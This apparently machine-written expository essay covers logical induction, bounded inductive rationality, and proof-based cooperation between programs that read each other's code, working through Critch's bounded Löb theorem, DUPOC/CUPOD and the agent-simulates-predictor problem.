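We can picture a share in φ as a ticket that the seller redeems for $1 when the prover publishes φ. One objection is that if only a proof triggers payment, the price should be the probability that φ is provable, which differs from the probability that φ is true. An independent sentence and its negation would then both be worth nothing.

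The logical induction criterion values a trader's shares by whether their sentences are true in each world. It doesn't involve payment, so the picture of shares that pay out when a sentence is proved is misleading. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither sentence alone. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the prover publishes "φ or ψ", at least one of the sentences is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader has gained at least $5. Similarly, the prices of an independent sentence and its negation must add up to 1 in the limit, whereas they would add up to 0 if they measured provability.

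For sentences that the axioms prove or refute, truth and provability agree as long as the axioms prove nothing false. A difference remains for independent sentences, and here the objection is partly right. The limiting price of φ is the total weight of the worlds that are consistent with the axioms and in which φ holds, and some of these worlds include statements that are false of the ordinary whole numbers.

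For example, if PA is consistent, then "PA is consistent" is true, but its limiting price for a logical inductor over PA is below 1 and needn't even be high. However, for any computable function f, the price on day n of "PA yields no contradiction by a proof of at most f(n) symbols" tends to 1. Similarly, if a program never halts but PA can't prove this, "this program halts" has a positive limiting price, but the price on day n of "this program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0.

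A different rule for settling bets wouldn't remove this gap. The price of every true statement about all whole numbers would approach 1 only if the method satisfied Gaifman's condition, which no computable method with coherent limits can do. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) continues research on such limitations in computable inductive logics.

### From prices to decisions

A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't choose actions or decide which sentences are worth thinking about. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend the approach to agents that make decisions. They object that standard theories of choice assume logical omniscience, an assumption that leads to contradictions when the environment can contain a description of the agent.

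The agent makes a series of decisions and estimates the reward from each choice. In the long run, its average estimate must not exceed its average reward. It also considers *hypotheses*, efficient programs that recommend an option and predict its reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and can reject it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the predictions.

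Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between 5 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a hard-to-compute digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 9 cents. In tests the ticket pays about 10 cents on average, so the agent can't reject this hypothesis and must eventually expect at least 9 cents. Another hypothesis promises 20 cents, but the ticket pays about 10 cents less than that per test, so the agent can reject it. The agent therefore learns to value the ticket at about 10 cents.

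This theory does not have to value open bets, because each reward arrives before the next decision. It therefore has no counterpart to the theorem about independent sentences, where bets never pay out.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses the circularity that arises when a predictor's environment depends on the predictor itself. It uses an oracle, an idealised source of answers to questions about the predictor's own probabilities. Those probabilities depend on the oracle's answers, and the answers must be correct about the probabilities. The paper proves that mutually consistent probabilities and answers exist by finding a fixed point, much as Garrabrant and colleagues find prices that take into account the orders that result from them.

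Logical induction may also be useful for programs that act on the result of a limited proof search. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses programs that cooperate with another program only if they can prove a certain statement about it within their budget. Such a search either finds a proof or doesn't, and the paper presents logical induction as one way to assign the statement something like a probability when the search finds no proof.

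## What happens when a program acts on a proof search that finds nothing?

A program that has to act can't always wait for a proof. In the simplest design, it searches for a proof of one sentence, takes one action if it finds a proof, and otherwise takes a fixed default action. The default action can help determine whether the sentence is true if the sentence is about the program itself or about another program that reads its code, but not if it is about a digit of π.

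### A game between programs that read each other's code

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs for each player:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting gains one point whatever the other player does. Standard game theory therefore predicts that both will defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer to get 2.

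The players can also be programs that read each other's source code before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both designers submit it, neither can gain by switching to a different program. But adding a comment to one copy makes both defect.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that search for proofs about each other instead. Each has a proof budget of k characters:

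- DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects.
- CUPOD(k), for "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof that its opponent will defect against it. If it finds one, it defects. Otherwise it cooperates.

Against a program that always defects, CUPOD(10) cooperates, because no proof of the opponent's defection fits into ten characters. CUPOD(10^9) finds a proof and defects. If the axioms prove only true sentences, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, and CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

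For large k, two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate with each other. This is hard to foresee because each copy cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first and both searches will run out. When Critch and his co-authors asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% predicted that both searches would fail.

### Löb's theorem and its bounded version

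The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If PA proves "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ", then PA proves φ. For example, PA proves "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof in PA, then it is true" only if it also proves the Riemann hypothesis.

Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, so it doesn't apply directly to programs that can only search for proofs up to a certain length. Critch proved a version that does. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that sets a limit on proof length for each k. Suppose the axioms prove, for all k at once, that p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the axioms prove p(k) for every k above some threshold.

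The budget f(k) has to grow fast enough. Merely writing k in binary takes about log2 k characters, or 40 when k is a trillion. The proof of the theorem also has to establish that certain other proofs exist. Let E(n) be a number of characters that is always enough to prove "φ has a proof of at most n characters" when φ does have one. Critch's condition is that f(k) must eventually exceed every fixed multiple of E(c log k), for every constant c. He expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical proof systems, in which case f(k) only has to outgrow log k. (The 2022 paper words the condition more weakly, but f(k) = k satisfies both versions.)

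### Why the two programs cooperate

Let p(k) be the sentence "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find one and cooperate, so p(k) is true. The axioms can prove this implication from the code, for all k at once. That is the premise of the bounded theorem with f(k) = k, so the two programs cooperate for every k above some threshold.

The case k = 10^12 shows how the proof avoids an endless regress. The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself: "if ψ has a proof of at most a million characters, then p(k)". The million is √k, but any length well above log k and well below k works. Suppose, for illustration, that proving a proof exists takes 100 times as many characters as the proof itself.

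1. Assume that ψ has a proof of at most a million characters.
2. Then "ψ has a proof of at most a million characters" has a proof of at most 100 million characters.
3. Together, these two proofs yield p(k) by modus ponens. The combined proof has about 101 million characters, far below the budget of a trillion.
4. Both programs therefore find a proof of p(k) and cooperate, so p(k) is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if ψ has a proof of at most a million characters, then p(k). This is what ψ states, so we have proved ψ.
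6. The same argument works for every large k, so one general proof of fixed length covers all of them. Applying it to k = 10^12 takes few extra characters, because the number itself has only about 40 binary digits. If the result is shorter than a million characters, the assumption in step 1 is true.
7. By ψ, p(k) is true.

No step requires a proof that one program proves that the other proves that the first will cooperate, and so on. The programs also cooperate regardless of the order in which they search for proofs, though trying this proof first would let them cooperate almost immediately, while an alphabetical search could take longer than anyone can wait.

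### Reversing the default

For CUPOD, we can repeat the argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates". If "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy" has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find one and defect, which makes the sentence true. So for large k, both defect:

| Program | Default | Two copies, budget too small for any proof | Two copies, budget above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
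| DUPOC | defect | both defect, 1 point each | both cooperate, 2 points each |
| CUPOD | cooperate | both cooperate, 2 points each | both defect, 1 point each |

With a large proof budget, each program does the opposite of its default when it plays against itself. CUPOD therefore does worse against itself than the other program does, even though its default of cooperating makes it look friendlier.

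The sentence "both copies cooperate" is therefore provable for DUPOC and refutable for CUPOD, although both programs use the same axioms and budget. What a program does when its search finds nothing helps determine which sentences about itself the search settles.

A program's default action can also keep a true sentence undecided. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for a proof that it will defect against its copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding a proof would make the program cooperate and so make the proved sentence false. If the axioms are sound (they prove only true sentences), the search therefore finds nothing and the program defects. A record of the whole failed search would prove that the program defects, but that proof is longer than the program's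 search limit. Raising the limit doesn't help, because it produces a different program whose failed search takes even longer to record.

Even experts can miss a self-fulfilling sentence. Critch, Dennis and Russell set an exercise, which they labelled easy, about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. They answered that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large k, it defects against every opponent. A proof of the sentence would make the program defect, and the sentence would then be true because its "if" part would be false. This argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does, so the bounded theorem applies to every opponent.

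### When one program must prove that another's search fails

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC(k) plays against CUPOD(k), DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The programs are identical except that the words "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, but this symmetry was not enough for a proof, because a proof checker might not treat the two words alike.

Duclaux and colleagues built a version of PA in which swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns every proof into another proof of the same length. DUPOC searches for a proof of "CUPOD cooperates", and CUPOD searches for a proof of "DUPOC defects". The swap turns each of these sentences into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect after DUPOC had proved that it would cooperate, which is impossible with sound axioms. Both searches therefore fail, and by default DUPOC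 defects and CUPOD cooperates. DUPOC gets 3 points and CUPOD gets 0, whatever the search budget. Duclaux and colleagues checked this result with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs.

Other pairings remain open. In one, DUPOC(k) faces a program that defects only if it can prove within k characters that its opponent is CUPOD(k). That search fails, so the program cooperates. DUPOC(k) will cooperate only if it can prove within k characters that the program cooperates, which requires proving that the program's k-character search fails.

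DUPOC has to prove both that it and CUPOD are different programs and that no proof of about k characters derives a contradiction from the axioms. The second part is needed because contradictory axioms would prove everything, including that the two programs are the same. The known bounds on the length of such consistency proofs leave open whether one can fit into about k characters. If DUPOC finds a proof, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DUPOC defects and gets 3 points.

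### What the results assume

The bounded theorem shows that a threshold for k exists but doesn't give its value. *Math for AI safety* lists finding an explicit threshold for two cooperating programs as an open problem. It suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

The threshold depends partly on E, the length needed to prove that a proof exists. Critch gave only an informal argument that E is roughly linear. Duclaux and colleagues proved a polynomial bound of degree 16 for their system. This is enough for very large k, but (log2 k)^16 exceeds k until k reaches about 3 × 10^32, so the bound doesn't help show cooperation at any budget a computer could search. The true value of E may be much lower.

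The axioms must also be sound. If they proved something false, DUPOC might cooperate with a program that defects. The programs rely on soundness without proving it. By Löb's theorem, axioms that proved "if φ has a proof, then φ" for every φ would prove every sentence, including contradictions.

Finally, each program must have its opponent's exact source code, although the two don't need to be copies. Critch extends his result to any two programs that each cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will cooperate, if each program's budget includes an allowance for the length of its opponent's code. The two budgets can differ, as long as both are above a threshold. The programs can also choose with some randomness. If each cooperates with probability 0.95 after proving that the other's probability of cooperating is at least 0.95, both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

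Uncertainty about the opponent's code is more damaging. Duclaux and colleagues consider a version of DUPOC that receives only a probability distribution over possible opponents and cooperates if enough of the probability falls on programs that provably cooperate. An opponent can exploit this version, because proofs that other programs cooperate don't guarantee that the actual opponent will.

### When a larger budget costs the agent money

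The problem known as "agent simulates predictor" is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
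| Takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent has a much larger budget than the predictor and can work out everything the predictor does. Suppose the predictor searches for a proof of at most M characters that the agent will take only the opaque box. It fills the box if it finds such a proof and otherwise leaves it empty.

*What a reduction of "could" could look like*, a forum post, describes an agent that searches for proofs, up to N characters long, of sentences such as "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,000", then takes the action with the highest proved payoff. If its axioms are sound, the agent always receives the payoff it has proved for the action it takes.

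First suppose that N is large enough for the agent to trace the predictor's whole search. If the predictor had filled the box, the agent would prove this, conclude that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and take both. But the predictor would have filled the box only after proving that the agent would take just one, and sound axioms can't prove something false. So the predictor finds no proof and leaves the box empty. The agent proves that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

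Now suppose the agent's budget is small and M is large enough for the predictor to trace the agent's whole run. If the agent takes only the opaque box, the record of its run is a proof that it does, and the predictor finds that proof. If the agent's budget has room for a short general argument, it can then prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000. It can't prove that taking both pays more, because it would then take both and get only $1,000. So the weaker agent takes one box and gets $999,000 more than the stronger agent.

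One could defend the stronger agent's choice, since the box really is empty when the agent chooses. The discussion of *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a forum post on a similar model, gives a different defence, that the agent's axioms don't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. But the discussion still calls it worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box pays $0 and can't prove that it pays $1,000,000.

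Another response is that the problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on how the agent reasons as well as on what it does. An agent that takes one box after a computation too complicated for the predictor to follow gets nothing. This is true, but DUPOC also rewards only the cooperation it can prove, and it seems reasonable for a predictor with limited resources to do the same.

Most proposed answers stop the agent from acting on everything it can work out. The agent could act only on proofs short enough for the predictor to follow, but it would then need to know roughly how large the predictor's budget is. Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page, has the agent use a little computation to choose a policy for using the results of later, longer computations. The agent can then decide to take one box before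 it has worked out whether the box is full. This helps only if the early reasoning is good enough to recognise the advantage of taking one box, and the predictor can follow that reasoning.

Critch's theorem suggests a more definite policy, under which the agent takes only the opaque box if it can prove that the box is full, and otherwise takes both boxes. The predictor fills the opaque box if it can prove that the agent will take only that one, so the two programs have the same structure as a pair of DUPOC programs. If their budgets meet the theorem's conditions, the box is full and the agent gets $1,000,000, even if the agent's budget is far larger than the predictor's. The policy requires the agent to leave the other $1,000 behind after proving that both boxes contain money.
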